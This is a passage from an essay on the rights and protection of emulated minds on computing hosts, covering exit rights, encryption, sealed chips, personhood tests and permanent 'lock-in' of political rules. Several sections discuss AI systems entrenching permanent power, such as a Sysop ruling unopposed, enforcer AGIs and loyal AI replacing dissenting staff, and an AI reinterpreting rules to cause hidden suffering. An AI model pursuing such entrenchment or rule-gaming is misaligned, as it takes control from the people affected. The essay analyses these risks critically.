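Leaving an ordinary host is less drastic, since there may be courts and other hosts outside, but Ruth would still need five things. The table shows how a host that controls what she sees and hears could cheat her of each, and what someone outside could do about it.

| What she needs | How the host could cheat | What somebody outside could do |
|---|---|---|
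| A complete copy of herself that will run elsewhere | Leave out some memories, or use a format that only its own machines can run | Ask the new arrival about earlier conversations, and require a common format |
| Proof that the old copy isn't still running | Show her a deletion that never happened | Inspect the machines, except any the host has hidden |
| Somewhere to go | Simulate a new host and move her there | Confirm that she has arrived |
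| Knowledge that it exists | Forge news that the other hosts have failed | Teach residents about the alternatives, as UniGov does |
| A way to ask | Block the request, or restore her to a time before she wanted to leave | Ask her regularly, without waiting to hear from her |

Even an honest host would find the copy awkward to send. If Ruth's mind takes up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, an illustrative range based on mouse neurons, a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take 12 to 24 days to transmit her. The host could pause her during the transfer or ship her on disks instead. A host that wanted to keep her could delay the transfer for months by claiming a fault on the line.

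Sending the file also creates a second Ruth. If the host pauses her before copying her and never runs the old state again, she wakes up only at the new host. If it starts the old state a year later, that Ruth will remember asking to leave, find herself still in the city, and conclude that the transfer failed. The Ruth who left won't know this has happened. An inspector could fill a machine's memory with random numbers and check that the machine can return them all, which would show that it had no room left for a copy of her. But this wouldn't rule out a copy on a disk stored elsewhere. In practice, a right to leave would need heavy penalties for keeping copies and rewards for engineers who reported them.

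Ruth could also believe she has left when she hasn't. She asks to go, says goodbye to her friends, and wakes up in a new city with a different company's name on the gate. Letters arrive from her old friends, and they may even be genuine. Yet she might still be on the old host's machines, because moving to another place on them would look exactly the same to her as moving to another host. The host could even encourage her old neighbours to apply, and show them her happy letters as proof that it lets people go. The trick can be exposed only if someone at the real destination is expecting her.

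A resident's request to leave is easier to protect if she can make it away from her host. The law could require every resident to spend one day a year on a neutral host's machines, where an official would ask her whether she wanted to go back. A host that failed to send someone would reveal that it was holding her. It could still edit a resident to be homesick before sending her, and the neutral host could steal a copy of her, so this arrangement would make abuse harder but not impossible.

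### When nobody leaves

Alexander thinks the right to leave protects people partly because they can threaten to leave a community if it oppresses them. A simple bargaining model shows how much that threat might be worth. All the figures are illustrative, and zero stands for a life no better or worse than not existing.

Suppose Ruth and her host can produce 100 between them if they cooperate. If they can't agree on terms, the host will run a copy of some other worker in her place and get 95, while Ruth, who has nowhere to go, will get nothing. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. When they are dividing a fixed amount, each side gets what it would have had anyway, plus half of whatever is left:

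Ruth's share = r + (100 − r − h) / 2

Here r is what Ruth would get elsewhere, and h is what the host would get without her. With r = 0 and h = 95, she gets 2.5 and the host gets 97.5.

Now suppose somebody else offers her a life worth 60. She won't stay for less than 60, and the host won't accept less than 95. Those add up to 155, so no division of 100 satisfies them both. She leaves and gets 60, and the host gets its 95 from the replacement.

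If the host can't replace her so easily, the same offer helps her without her having to go anywhere.

| What the host would get without her | Ruth's share with nowhere to go | Ruth's share with an outside offer of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 (she stays) |
| 30 | 35 | 65 (she stays) |
| 95 | 2.5 | 60 (she leaves) |

In the first two rows, the right to leave raises her share by 30 even though nobody leaves. An outsider who counted only departures might therefore think the right was worthless.

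A commercial host, though, seems to have little reason to offer 60 to someone so easy to replace. If any host can get 95 without Ruth, her marginal contribution is only 5, and by Nozick's own argument competing hosts would bid no more than that. Perfect freedom to move between them would raise her share from 2.5 to 5. She could get 60 only from friends who wanted her in particular, from hardware she had bought with her savings, or from a public refuge like Alexander's capital.

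So far, the worst the host can do in the model is stop running her. Suppose it can also credibly threaten to give her a life worth −100 if she refuses its terms, and carrying out the threat would leave it no worse off. Then r is −100 and her share is −47.5. She would agree to a life worse than not existing because the alternative was worse still. If she could escape to a refuge where life was only just worth living, the threat would fail and her share would return to 2.5. In theory, the power to end her own program would protect her equally well, but a host with a backup could start her again.

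## Privacy, encryption and hidden cruelty

A host can threaten Ruth with a life worse than death only if nobody can see what it does to her and stop it. Residents with private worlds can be cruel in the same way to anyone they create there. Yudkowsky feared a "hell polis" of this kind, and his remedy was a host present beneath every world.

Suppose every resident of Ruth's city has a private world, and Victor, one of the million residents, fills his with people he tortures. If the host can look into every world, it can find Victor's victims and free them. But it can also read Ruth's thoughts, and because anyone who can read a file on their own machine can usually change it too, the host can control her. If the residents use encryption to keep the host out, both Ruth and Victor are safer from it. The host can still cut the power, but it can't tell which world is Victor's, so it would have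 to stop all of them.

### Who counts as a person

On 15 March 2001 Justin Corwin described an experiment to Yudkowsky. Corwin would create some minds, about as intelligent as humans or slightly less, to study a minor point in game theory. Most of them would get hurt. At the end he would reclaim the matter they ran on, which would kill them all. He asked whether the Sysop would return an error.

Yudkowsky asked Corwin how he would like to find out that he was a model in somebody's imagination and had no rights. He said Corwin could do his research, but not in enough detail to produce a citizen. Corwin also asked why he couldn't leave the Sysop's space. Yudkowsky replied that any starship would be made of "SysopMatter", as would anything Corwin built when he arrived. The Sysop could probably leave unmodified biology alone.

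Bradbury's short-lived companion, from the same evening, was a harder case because Bradbury proposed to give her a false memory of informed consent to her own end. Yudkowsky answered, "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure". The woman he imagined had really agreed to let anyone copy and destroy her. The companion would sincerely tell an inspector that she had consented too, even though she hadn't, so the inspector would have to find out how Bradbury made her.

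Four days later Yudkowsky explained the general rule that a creator has some control over what kind of mind to make, but once the mind exists it is an independent citizen, however weak. Bradbury said that in that case he would not program conscious beings. He expected everyone to build things that looked, walked and talked like conscious beings but fell outside the legal definition, or the Sysop's. Yudkowsky said this was exactly as it should be, and that people who wanted to run historical simulations should use zombies.

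Someone therefore has to decide which programs are persons, and neither man said how. Corwin would need to know how much detail was too much. Bradbury's builders would want to get as close to the limit as possible, since the most convincing companion would sell best. If Chalmers is right about replacing neurons, a companion whose parts do the same work as a person's brain is conscious regardless of her legal status. Yudkowsky also ruled out partial rights for weaker minds, so a program just over the line would get full citizenship and one just under it would get no rights.

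Even a very good test would make many mistakes. Suppose residents start a million new programs a day, 100 of them contain a person, and the test is right 99% of the time, whether or not a program contains a person. It finds 99 of the 100 and misses one. It also stops 9,999 harmless programs, so about 99% of the programs it stops have nobody in them. The residents would soon demand a more lenient test, which would miss more people.

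### The hells of *Surface Detail*

In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), the torturers are whole societies. They run simulated hells for the mind-states of their dead, and other societies want to abolish these hells. The two sides have agreed to settle the question with a simulated war. The Culture, a powerful civilisation that hates the hells, stays out of the war and promises to accept the result.

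The people running the hells know what happens in them, so a host that could see into every world would not have solved this problem. One species, the Pavuleans, uses the threat of hell to control the living. Two Pavulean academics, Prin and Chay, enter their society's hell to gather evidence for the public. Prin gets out and testifies before parliament, but has to leave Chay behind.

The Culture's promise avoids a real war and respects the other societies' independence. But the dead never agreed to let a war game decide whether their torture continues, so it is hard to see why the result should bind anyone who could rescue them. The anti-hell side apparently agrees, since it tries to hack the war game and then takes the war into the real world.

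The outcome depends on the hardware. A businessman called Veppers has acquired about 70% of all the hells and runs them on his country estate. He wants to escape his contracts, so he secretly arranges an attack on his own property, which destroys the machines and the hells with them. Destroying a hell stops the torture, but it also kills any victims not copied out first. Many people would call that a mercy if the alternative were endless torture. Destroying the hardware would be much harder to justify in Ruth's city, where the same machines also run a million other people.

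### Rules against a cleverer mind

The host could avoid looking into private worlds by building rules into them. One rule could stop people from creating a mind that doesn't enthusiastically consent to exist, and another could stop them from torturing the minds they create. The critic of the Elysium plan who feared that Bob's AI might find a way to hurt Steve gives an example that gets around both rules.

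Bob wants an ethical AI to run his world, and believes such an AI must punish heretics like Steve. Bob's AI can't touch Steve, so it designs "OldSteve", the person Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve thinks he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. Nobody tortures him, so a test for torture finds nothing wrong, but the AI has designed him so that his own thoughts make him suffer horribly. Steve considers OldSteve a version of himself and would be horrified.

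The plan's defender replies that Bob's AI shouldn't know that Steve exists. The critic thinks this would mean deleting a large part of people's memories. The defender admits that the AI could still create someone similar to Steve, and that there may be no clear boundary. The best available safeguard might be informed consent, plus a check on how much of a mind's life is miserable.

The defender also suggests letting anyone block a computation by giving up as many resources as it uses. The critic points out that ten people with modest needs could then kill nine people they disliked. If everyone started with equal shares, each of the ten would give up nine-tenths of a share and live on the rest.

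The critic would rather give Steve some influence over what other people's AIs want to do to him, because closing this one gap would leave others. But somebody would still have to inspect those AIs to find out what they want.

The objection is stronger against rules that need interpreting than against purely mathematical ones. A clever AI can find an unforeseen meaning of "consent" or "torture", but if an encryption scheme is sound, reinterpreting words won't let anyone read the file without the key. That makes encryption attractive to a resident whose host is much cleverer than she is.

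### Computing on encrypted minds

Ordinary encryption protects Ruth only in storage. *Homomorphic encryption* allows the host to run her without decrypting her.

In a toy version of this encryption, Ruth's secret key is 97, and she hides each number by adding a random multiple of 97. She turns 3 into 488 (3 + 5 × 97) and 4 into 780 (4 + 8 × 97). The host adds these without knowing the key and gets 1,268. When Ruth divides that by 97, the remainder is 7, which is 3 + 4. If the host multiplies them instead, it gets 380,640, and the remainder is 12, which is 3 × 4. A computer can build any calculation out of additions and multiplications, so in principle the host could run a whole mind this way.

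The toy version is easy to break, so real schemes also add random noise to each number. The noise grows as the host computes, and the host must periodically run a slow procedure called bootstrapping to reduce it.

Somebody must also hold the key. If the host has it, the encryption is useless, but if a friend has it, Ruth can't speak to the outside world without the friend. *Secure homes for digital people*, an essay posted on LessWrong, proposes putting the key inside an *obfuscated* program, which is scrambled so that people can run it but can't find its secrets. Ruth would control her virtual home and decide what to hear from outside and when to pause herself. Obfuscating all of her would slow her down by a factor of about ten billion, so the essay suggests obfuscating only a small controller, which would check and decrypt the results while the rest of Ruth ran under homomorphic encryption.

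The controller's checks are important because encryption alone doesn't protect Ruth from harm. A host can alter an encrypted computation it can't read. If the host has Ruth's public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it, it can encrypt a nightmare and feed it to her, though it will never find out how she reacted.

### The cost in speed

Computing on encrypted data can take thousands or even tens of thousands of times longer on current processors, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) gives examples from Kun's work at Google. A small fraud detector took about 2 seconds on encrypted data and half a millisecond on ordinary data, a 4,000-fold slowdown. A recommendation model slowed only 50-fold, but this compares an encrypted run on a graphics chip with an unencrypted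 run on an ordinary processor.

Language models are bigger, and so a little more like minds. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip to process an encrypted input of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes to generate one token with the same model.

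Kun wrote in September 2026 that every such system he knew of had to send each result back to the user, who decrypted it and prepared the next step. A resident who exists only on the server can't do that. The following month, *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) described a system that keeps the whole loop on the server. It takes 544 seconds on an H100 to produce one token from GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. If the same chip could produce 100 tokens a second without encryption (an illustrative figure), the slowdown would be about 54,000-fold.

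These overheads will probably fall. *Secure homes for digital people* guesses that homomorphic encryption will eventually slow a program by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With other techniques, the total slowdown might be as low as a factor of 2, though the essay also considers 10,000 plausible. The table applies these factors to a city whose machines can run a million unencrypted residents at human speed.

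| Slowdown | Basis | Time to live one subjective day | Residents the city could run at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hopeful guess in *Secure homes for digital people* | 2 days | 500,000 |
| 50 | Kun's recommendation model | 50 days | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | Cautious end of the guess for homomorphic encryption | 2.7 years | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | Kun's fraud detector | 11 years | 250 |
| 54,000 | GPT-2 small, at an illustrative 100 tokens a second unencrypted | 150 years | 18 |
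| 10 billion | Obfuscating the whole mind | 27 million years | None |

At a 4,000-fold slowdown, Ruth would experience only nine days of life if her host ran for a century. To keep up with her unencrypted friends, she would have to pay for 4,000 times as much hardware as each of them uses. Only the very rich could then afford privacy, and everyone else would have to choose between trusting the host and living thousands of times more slowly.

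Special chips might help. In March 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip that computes on encrypted data about 5,000 times faster than Intel's best ordinary processors, according to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use*. But that wouldn't bring Ruth close to normal speed, because her host would run its unencrypted residents on chips much faster than ordinary processors.

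### Sealed chips, proofs and split minds

A sealed chip decrypts Ruth inside a package that is very hard to open, so she can run at close to normal speed. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key for signing messages. When the chip loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs the fingerprint, which engineers call *attestation*. Ruth's friend outside compares this fingerprint with that of the program Ruth agreed to live in, and sends Ruth's encrypted state to the chip only if they match.

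The chip could also have stopped the host from erasing Ruth's Wednesday. In the design from *Secure homes for digital people*, the chip has a counter that only goes up, and it signs each input together with the current number. Ruth's program accepts an input only if it has the next number in the series. If the host loads her state from the previous midnight, she will be waiting for number 401. The chip has already reached 900 and will never sign 401 again, so she can't run.

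The drawback is that even an honest host can't revive Ruth from an old backup if an accident destroys her current state. A hostile host that overwrites her current state kills her instead of making her forget, which is worse for her but harder to hide from her neighbours.

The essay also describes a simpler device, which holds two secrets and will reveal only one of them. Before each step, Ruth's program turns the input into a string of 100 ones and zeros, and the host has to obtain the matching secret from each of 100 devices. If the host later tries the same step with a different input, the string will be different, and the host will need the second secret from some devices, which they will not reveal.

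All of this depends on nobody breaking into the hardware. Kun writes that some of his colleagues do that for a living, and that the way they talk "doesn't inspire confidence in secure enclaves", a common type of sealed hardware. The host would also have physical access to the chips for years. Residents would have to trust the manufacturer too, because it could impersonate any chip if it kept a list of the secret keys.

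With *verifiable computation*, the host runs Ruth and attaches a mathematical proof that each result follows from the agreed program and the given input. An outsider can check the proof with far less work than running her again. If the host secretly edited her, the proof would fail. But the host can still read her, and the proof doesn't show that the input was true. If the host gives her a forged letter and her program processes it correctly, the proof still passes. The host can also run a second copy of her without telling anyone.

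Finally, several hosts could each hold part of Ruth's mind. For example, Ruth's friend could split the number 42 by giving 17, chosen at random, to one host and 25 to another. If the numbers wrap around like those on a clock, neither host learns anything about the total. Each host can add such shares on its own, but the hosts have to exchange messages to multiply them. Fan and colleagues describe this traffic as a main source of overhead in running language models this way, and point out that the method is secure only if the hosts don't collude.

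For a brain, the delay might matter more than the amount of traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulation updates a thousand times for each second of Ruth's experience, and each update requires a 10-millisecond exchange between distant cities. She would run no faster than a tenth of human speed, however fast the machines were. A real system would probably need many exchanges for each update.

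The table shows what a hostile host could do to Ruth if it faced each protection on its own.

| Protection | Read her | Alter her unnoticed | Copy or restore her | Switch off its machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | No | Yes, but blindly | Yes | Yes |
| Sealed chip with a counter | Only by breaking the chip | Only by breaking the chip | Only by breaking the chip | Yes |
| Verifiable computation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
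| Splitting her among hosts | Only with the others' help | Only if the others fail to check | Only with the others' help | Yes |

None of these stops a host from switching off its own machines. *Secure homes for digital people* says a malicious operator could still kill the resident, and Fan and colleagues exclude denial of service from the attacks they consider. Splitting Ruth into shares held by different hosts helps a little. If any two of three shares are enough to rebuild her, one host can't destroy her by deleting its share, but two hosts acting together can read her. She can get more protection against being switched off only by making it easier for hosts to conspire against her privacy.

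Victor can use all these protections too. Sealed hardware would prevent the host from rescuing his victims, and homomorphic encryption would prevent it from even knowing they existed.

### Could an encrypted mind be conscious?

If encrypted minds felt nothing, Victor's victims would need no rescue, but Ruth would lose her own experience by encrypting herself. Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. Somebody encrypts a simulation of your brain homomorphically and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone here, the computer seems to be shuffling random symbols. Drucker asks whether it is producing your consciousness.

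*Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, an essay from October 2025, argues that it probably is:

1. A digital computer can be conscious if it runs the right program.
2. Encrypting the program makes no difference if the key is beside the computer, because encryption is then only another layer of translation.
3. Moving the key a centimetre further away makes no difference, and neither does repeating this until the key is a light year away.
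4. Destroying the distant key makes no difference, because someone's experience can't depend directly on events so far away.
5. An encrypted mind can therefore be conscious even if nobody has the key.

To illustrate the second step, the essay describes a hypothetical company that encrypts its emulated workers so that they will do their jobs without experiencing them. The company then decrypts the results, which might include papers about consciousness. It would be odd if the company could get the same work without the experience just by adding encryption.

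A doubter could still reject the second step. The host processes an encrypted value wherever it would have processed an ordinary one, so much of the program's structure survives. But nobody can tell from the machine alone whether a value means that a neuron is firing. In the toy scheme, 488 means 3 if the key is 97, but 84 if the key is 101.

In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach construct an encrypted input that has two meanings. Decrypted with one key, it might be a video of somebody asking your name, and with another, a video of a cat playing with yarn. A program that simulates a person then processes the encrypted input once. If anything that behaves like a person has that person's experience, this single run must be two very different experiences, hearing the question and watching the cat. Wegloop and Vach conclude that nobody can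 simulate consciousness.

One reply is that the run produces both experiences. Wegloop and Vach object that many ordinary physical processes would then produce huge numbers of experiences too. A better reply is that matching behaviour is not enough to link an algorithm with an experience. Many functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and Wegloop and Vach admit there could be other reasons to link the two. If their argument succeeds, it counts against ordinary emulations as well as encrypted ones.

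Aaronson tentatively explores another view, that a conscious system must constantly amplify microscopic events into permanent records, perhaps in a way that nobody could copy exactly. He says an encrypted brain might then not be conscious. But this view also casts doubt on whether any mind that runs as an ordinary, copyable program is conscious, so it gives a host no reason to think that Ruth is conscious but Victor's encrypted victims aren't. A host that accepts its ordinary residents as conscious should assume that its encrypted ones are too, because it would be a terrible mistake to assume wrongly that encryption prevents suffering.

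### Looking in only sometimes

The host might inspect a world only when somebody creates it or adds a new mind, and seal it afterwards. Attestation could then show that the world was still running the approved software. Without reading anyone's thoughts, the inspector could check whether that software allowed Victor to edit the inhabitants or lock them in. But the inspection wouldn't reveal a plan to beat them, because that cruelty would be in Victor's behaviour and not in the code. He might also slowly grow a mind inside a program that the inspector had approved as a game, so it would again matter who decides what counts as a person.

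After the world was sealed, a program could keep checking for torture inside the encryption and report only whether it had found any. Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes a thought experiment by Daniel Gottesman that shows both the promise and the difficulty of such checks. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, but can't decrypt them. She uploads her mind, encrypts it with the same key, and runs it together with the emails. If encrypted minds are conscious, she can now read the emails, but she can't tell anybody outside what they say without the decryption key.

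An inspector could enter Victor's world in the same way but would have the same trouble reporting back. If Victor held the key, he could decrypt the inspector's report and lie about it. Kun describes this problem for services that need to learn a single fact about a user's encrypted data. The user would have to prove, without revealing the key, that they had decrypted the answer honestly. Kun has heard that this is possible but hard to scale. Several outside keyholders could instead decrypt the answer together, but if they conspired, they could also decrypt everything else.

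Even a one-word report can reveal a lot if the host chooses the question. With 20 yes-or-no questions, the host could identify which of a million residents wrote an anonymous pamphlet, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The check would therefore have to be fixed and public, but a clever mind like Bob's AI could then design its cruelty to pass. A check that ran on a million worlds each day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would also give the host cause to open 100 innocent people's worlds every day. The Internet Society's *Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) mentions current proposals to scan encrypted data for illegal content, and warns that some claims about homomorphic encryption are unrealistic.

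When an alarm goes off, the host should probably pause the world before anyone opens it. Any victims would stop suffering at once, and if the alarm was false, the people inside would lose only some calendar time. The keyholders could then decide whether to look.

Another approach is to let the inhabitants report abuse. Every created mind would have the right to speak to somebody outside its world, and the approved software would include a way to do so that the creator couldn't block. Victor's victims could report him without having to escape first, as Prin had to, and Ruth's diary would stay private. The listener would have to be independent of Victor and the host, and have the power to get people out. This seems the most promising of the three compromises for minds that can talk, because nobody has to define cruelty in advance or look into worlds where no one has complained.

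It wouldn't help a mind that Victor had hidden, or one too simple to speak. It also might not help Bradbury's companion, who remembers consenting, or OldSteve, who thinks it is his duty to exist. A listener who asked how they were made might decide to help them anyway, but that would mean overruling what they said they wanted.

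## Rules that the residents can never change

A right to call for help protects the people in Victor's world only until somebody repeals it. Residents who value the right may want to make it impossible for anyone to repeal, including themselves. A host could do that for them, but it could also use the same methods to keep itself in charge forever.

### Resetting a city

*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes one way a leader could make rules permanent. In its scenario, a community of digital people forms its own government, which turns authoritarian and repeals their rights. The leader gets into the source code of their virtual environment, or sends robots to alter the server, and permanently fixes features such as who is in power or which religion is dominant. Whenever one of these features is about to change, the software either blocks the action or returns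 the whole community, including its people, to an earlier state.

When Ruth's host erased her memory of Wednesday, it also had to reset her neighbours, and then everyone they had talked to. Resetting the whole city avoids this problem because everyone forgets the same days.

The host must first detect the forbidden change. This is easy if the city records its leader's name in a register, since the software can refuse to overwrite the entry. But residents could leave the name alone and obey somebody else, as the Japanese did for centuries when shoguns ruled in the emperor's name. A change of religion is harder to define. People might keep attending the same services long after they stopped believing, and the host would have to read their diaries or their minds to find out. Such changes are easier to reset than to block, because the host can wait until they are obvious.

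To undo a revolution, the host must also have a backup of the city from before the revolutionaries met, since one from the night before the revolution would restore the group as well. If each mind takes up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, as in the earlier illustration, one backup of the million residents would fill 1.3 to 2.6 billion one-terabyte disks. The host could save space by storing only what had changed since the previous backup.

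Finally, the host has to make events turn out differently. If the software is deterministic and nothing new comes in from outside, the restored residents will live through the same months and revolt again. The host might change the weather, or delay the letter that brought two conspirators together, and repeat this until it gets the outcome it wants.

Suppose each year has a 20% chance of ending in a forbidden change, and the host reruns every year that does. The host then runs an average of 1.25 years for each year it keeps, so when the city's calendar shows that a century has passed, the residents have lived about 125 years and remember 100. If they hate their ruler so much that the chance is 90%, they live about 1,000 years for every century they remember.

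Political movements usually learn from their failures, but the residents of this city can't, because only the host remembers their earlier attempts. The host also knows who will join and what they will say. Only an outsider could warn the residents or tell them that their calendar is 25 years behind, so the host would have to block or forge contact with the outside. Karnofsky points out that outsiders could also hack or destroy the server, but after a long period of space settlement it might be light years from anyone who wanted to.

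The leader in his story lives in the same environment as everyone else, so the software would reset him too if he grew tired of power and called an election.

Karnofsky finds this disturbing because it could make authoritarian rule last, but he adds that "digital correction" could also ensure that no dictator ever gains power, or protect basic rights permanently. He thinks a good outcome would take patience and wisdom that people don't have today. Of his two methods, blocking protects rights better than resetting. If the software blocks Victor's attempt to torture someone, nobody suffers. If it resets the city afterwards, the victim has still been tortured, and a million other people lose their memories of that week. A kind host would therefore almost always block, while a tyrant could use either method.

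### Why rulers have lost power until now

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky lists what stopped the many emperors who wanted to keep things as they were forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cover much the same causes, with historical examples, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). The table combines the two lists.

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | Could a host of digital minds escape it? |
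|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death | Changes of policy after a Soviet or Chinese leader died | Yes, if the rulers are digital too |
| New generations | Young people with different values | Yes, if it creates nobody new or chooses their values |
| New technology | The printing press, which helped Protestantism spread | Perhaps, by banning inventions or running out of them |
| Ignorance | Governments that couldn't watch everyone | Mostly, since it can log what residents do |
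| Natural disasters | Droughts and floods | Mostly, with copies in distant places |
| Revolt | Coups by a ruler's own soldiers | Yes, if machines do the soldiers' work |
| Outside attack | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years | Only if nobody can attack it, or nobody wants to |

The deaths of rulers may matter less to political change than they seem to. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Other people evidently remove most dictators before old age does, so an immortal ruler would still need to prevent revolts and invasions.

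A host that used loyal AI systems would have no staff who could refuse its orders. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But Finnveden and his co-authors point out that people's goals are partly about themselves. If each copy pursued its own happiness, the copies could end up in conflict, and their government might not stay united for long.

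MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship is more likely to design its citizens to approve of it. It could then do without surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. A visitor would find a free press, open borders and a popular leader.

Karnofsky thinks outside attack is the cause that technology is least likely to remove, but he gives three ways it might still end: whoever developed advanced AI first could gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries, the major powers could divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space could turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. Assadi has the opposite concern in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. He worries that competition will push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as it did when farming replaced hunting and gathering. His list of what could prevent this is similar to Karnofsky's: a world government,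 strong cooperation between states or a strong advantage for defenders. So largely the same conditions that could let people choose their future could also let a few of them fix it for everyone else. A Sysop has no rivals, so it would meet these conditions completely.

A regime could gain permanent power in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose its chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each period after that. Its chance of never losing power is then about 81%. Even if the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would have a 12% chance of surviving 20 periods, which would total over ten million years because each is twice as long as the last.

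### Storing a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human, would let an institution pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about how likely this is to happen.

The easy part of making rules permanent is preserving their text. Suppose a host keeps three copies of its constitution in distant places, compares them every year and replaces any that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted in a year, the chance that two are corrupted in the same year is about three in a trillion, or about three in a million over a million years. Real error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with much less storage.

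But a text doesn't say what to do about things its writers never imagined. The proposal is therefore to preserve a mind that understands it. MacAskill's version, which draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, goes like this:

1. The ruling power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as its goal.
2. It lets this AGI run the country, or makes every military and police machine obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
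3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. As the enforcing systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, so that the country could ask them directly what they meant.

The enforcers have to keep learning about the world, and this could gradually change what they want. If a mind's values are spread through all its habits of thought, as they seem to be in humans, perfect copying won't prevent such changes, because the mind can change while its hardware works correctly. The three authors suggest waking several fresh copies of the original for each important decision, giving them the evidence in different orders, and letting them discuss it. If the copies disagreed because of the order in which they had seen the evidence, the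 institution would know that the order had influenced them. It could also reset its ordinary workers often. If it still feared that their values would drift, it could ban the arguments that caused the drift, halt philosophy, or stop all technological progress.

The paper acknowledges that its analysis can't identify and exclude every source of drift. Its confidence is highest for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because such a civilisation could safely stagnate. Over trillions of years, a civilisation might meet aliens or physical events that nobody has predicted. The paper gives at least a 20% probability that stability over trillions of years is feasible. It also warns that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and might for AI systems too.

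Hanson isn't persuaded that immortal minds would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, he observes that firms, cities and nations can last a very long time, yet their values often change greatly, as do those of individual people. Software, too, "consistently rots". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks immortality alone would keep values stable, but a host might reload its original mind, which no city has ever done. The software analogy is still better than it looks. Programs usually rot because the systems around them change, and engineers have to keep modifying them to cope. An institution could avoid this by freezing everything, including its residents, but to grow and compete it would have to keep changing itself.

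MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, while in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change things but never do. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", which covers effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make its future better or worse. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of a group that studies lock-in, grants that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps the shorter one. The difference matters less to Ruth than to a forecaster, because she can't change the rules in either case.

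### A good host over a million years

These arguments apply to kind hosts as well as tyrants. In March 2001 Fehlinger reasoned that the Sysop's residents would probably want to become more numerous and more intelligent. The Sysop would then have to keep enlarging itself, perhaps forever, to out-think any conspiracy among them. He asked what would happen if it changed unexpectedly and needed "a mid-Eternity course correction".

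Even a tiny risk adds up over such a period. If a host has a constant yearly chance p of becoming corrupt, its chance of staying sound for n years is (1 − p)^n. The table shows this chance for illustrative values.

| Yearly chance of corruption | Sound after 1,000 years | Sound after a million years | Sound after a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% | Almost 0% |
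| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |

If corruption comes from learning and thinking, the years that matter are those the host experiences. A Sysop would experience a million years of thought in 1,000 calendar years if it thought a thousand times faster than a human.

If the risk of corruption stays constant, the host will almost certainly become corrupt eventually. It could avoid this only as MacAskill's world government does, by making each failure less likely than the last. A growing Sysop might manage this because it would get better at checking itself, but it could also make a mistake each time it expands.

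Reloading the original Sysop is less helpful here than in the scenario of *AGI and Lock-in*, which requires only roughly human-level AI and would let a dominant institution forbid anything better. The Sysop can't stay at that level unless it stops its residents from outgrowing it. After a million years of growth, its original version might understand very little about the current one. A chain of versions, each checking a slightly more intelligent successor, might work better, but small errors could accumulate along it.

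Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly superintelligence would resign as Sysop if the arrangement stopped serving Friendliness. This assumes that the Sysop is still Friendly, and Fehlinger was worried that it might not be. If its idea of Friendliness had drifted, it would judge the arrangement by the altered idea and find nothing wrong.

Some changes are improvements. Madison owned slaves, and few people today would want his views to determine who counts as a person. If a Sysop had permanently enforced the most enlightened opinions of 1787, its founders would have called any later improvement drift. Resisting all change would preserve the founders' mistakes, but a host that accepts good arguments may also accept clever bad ones.

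### Fixing a few rules

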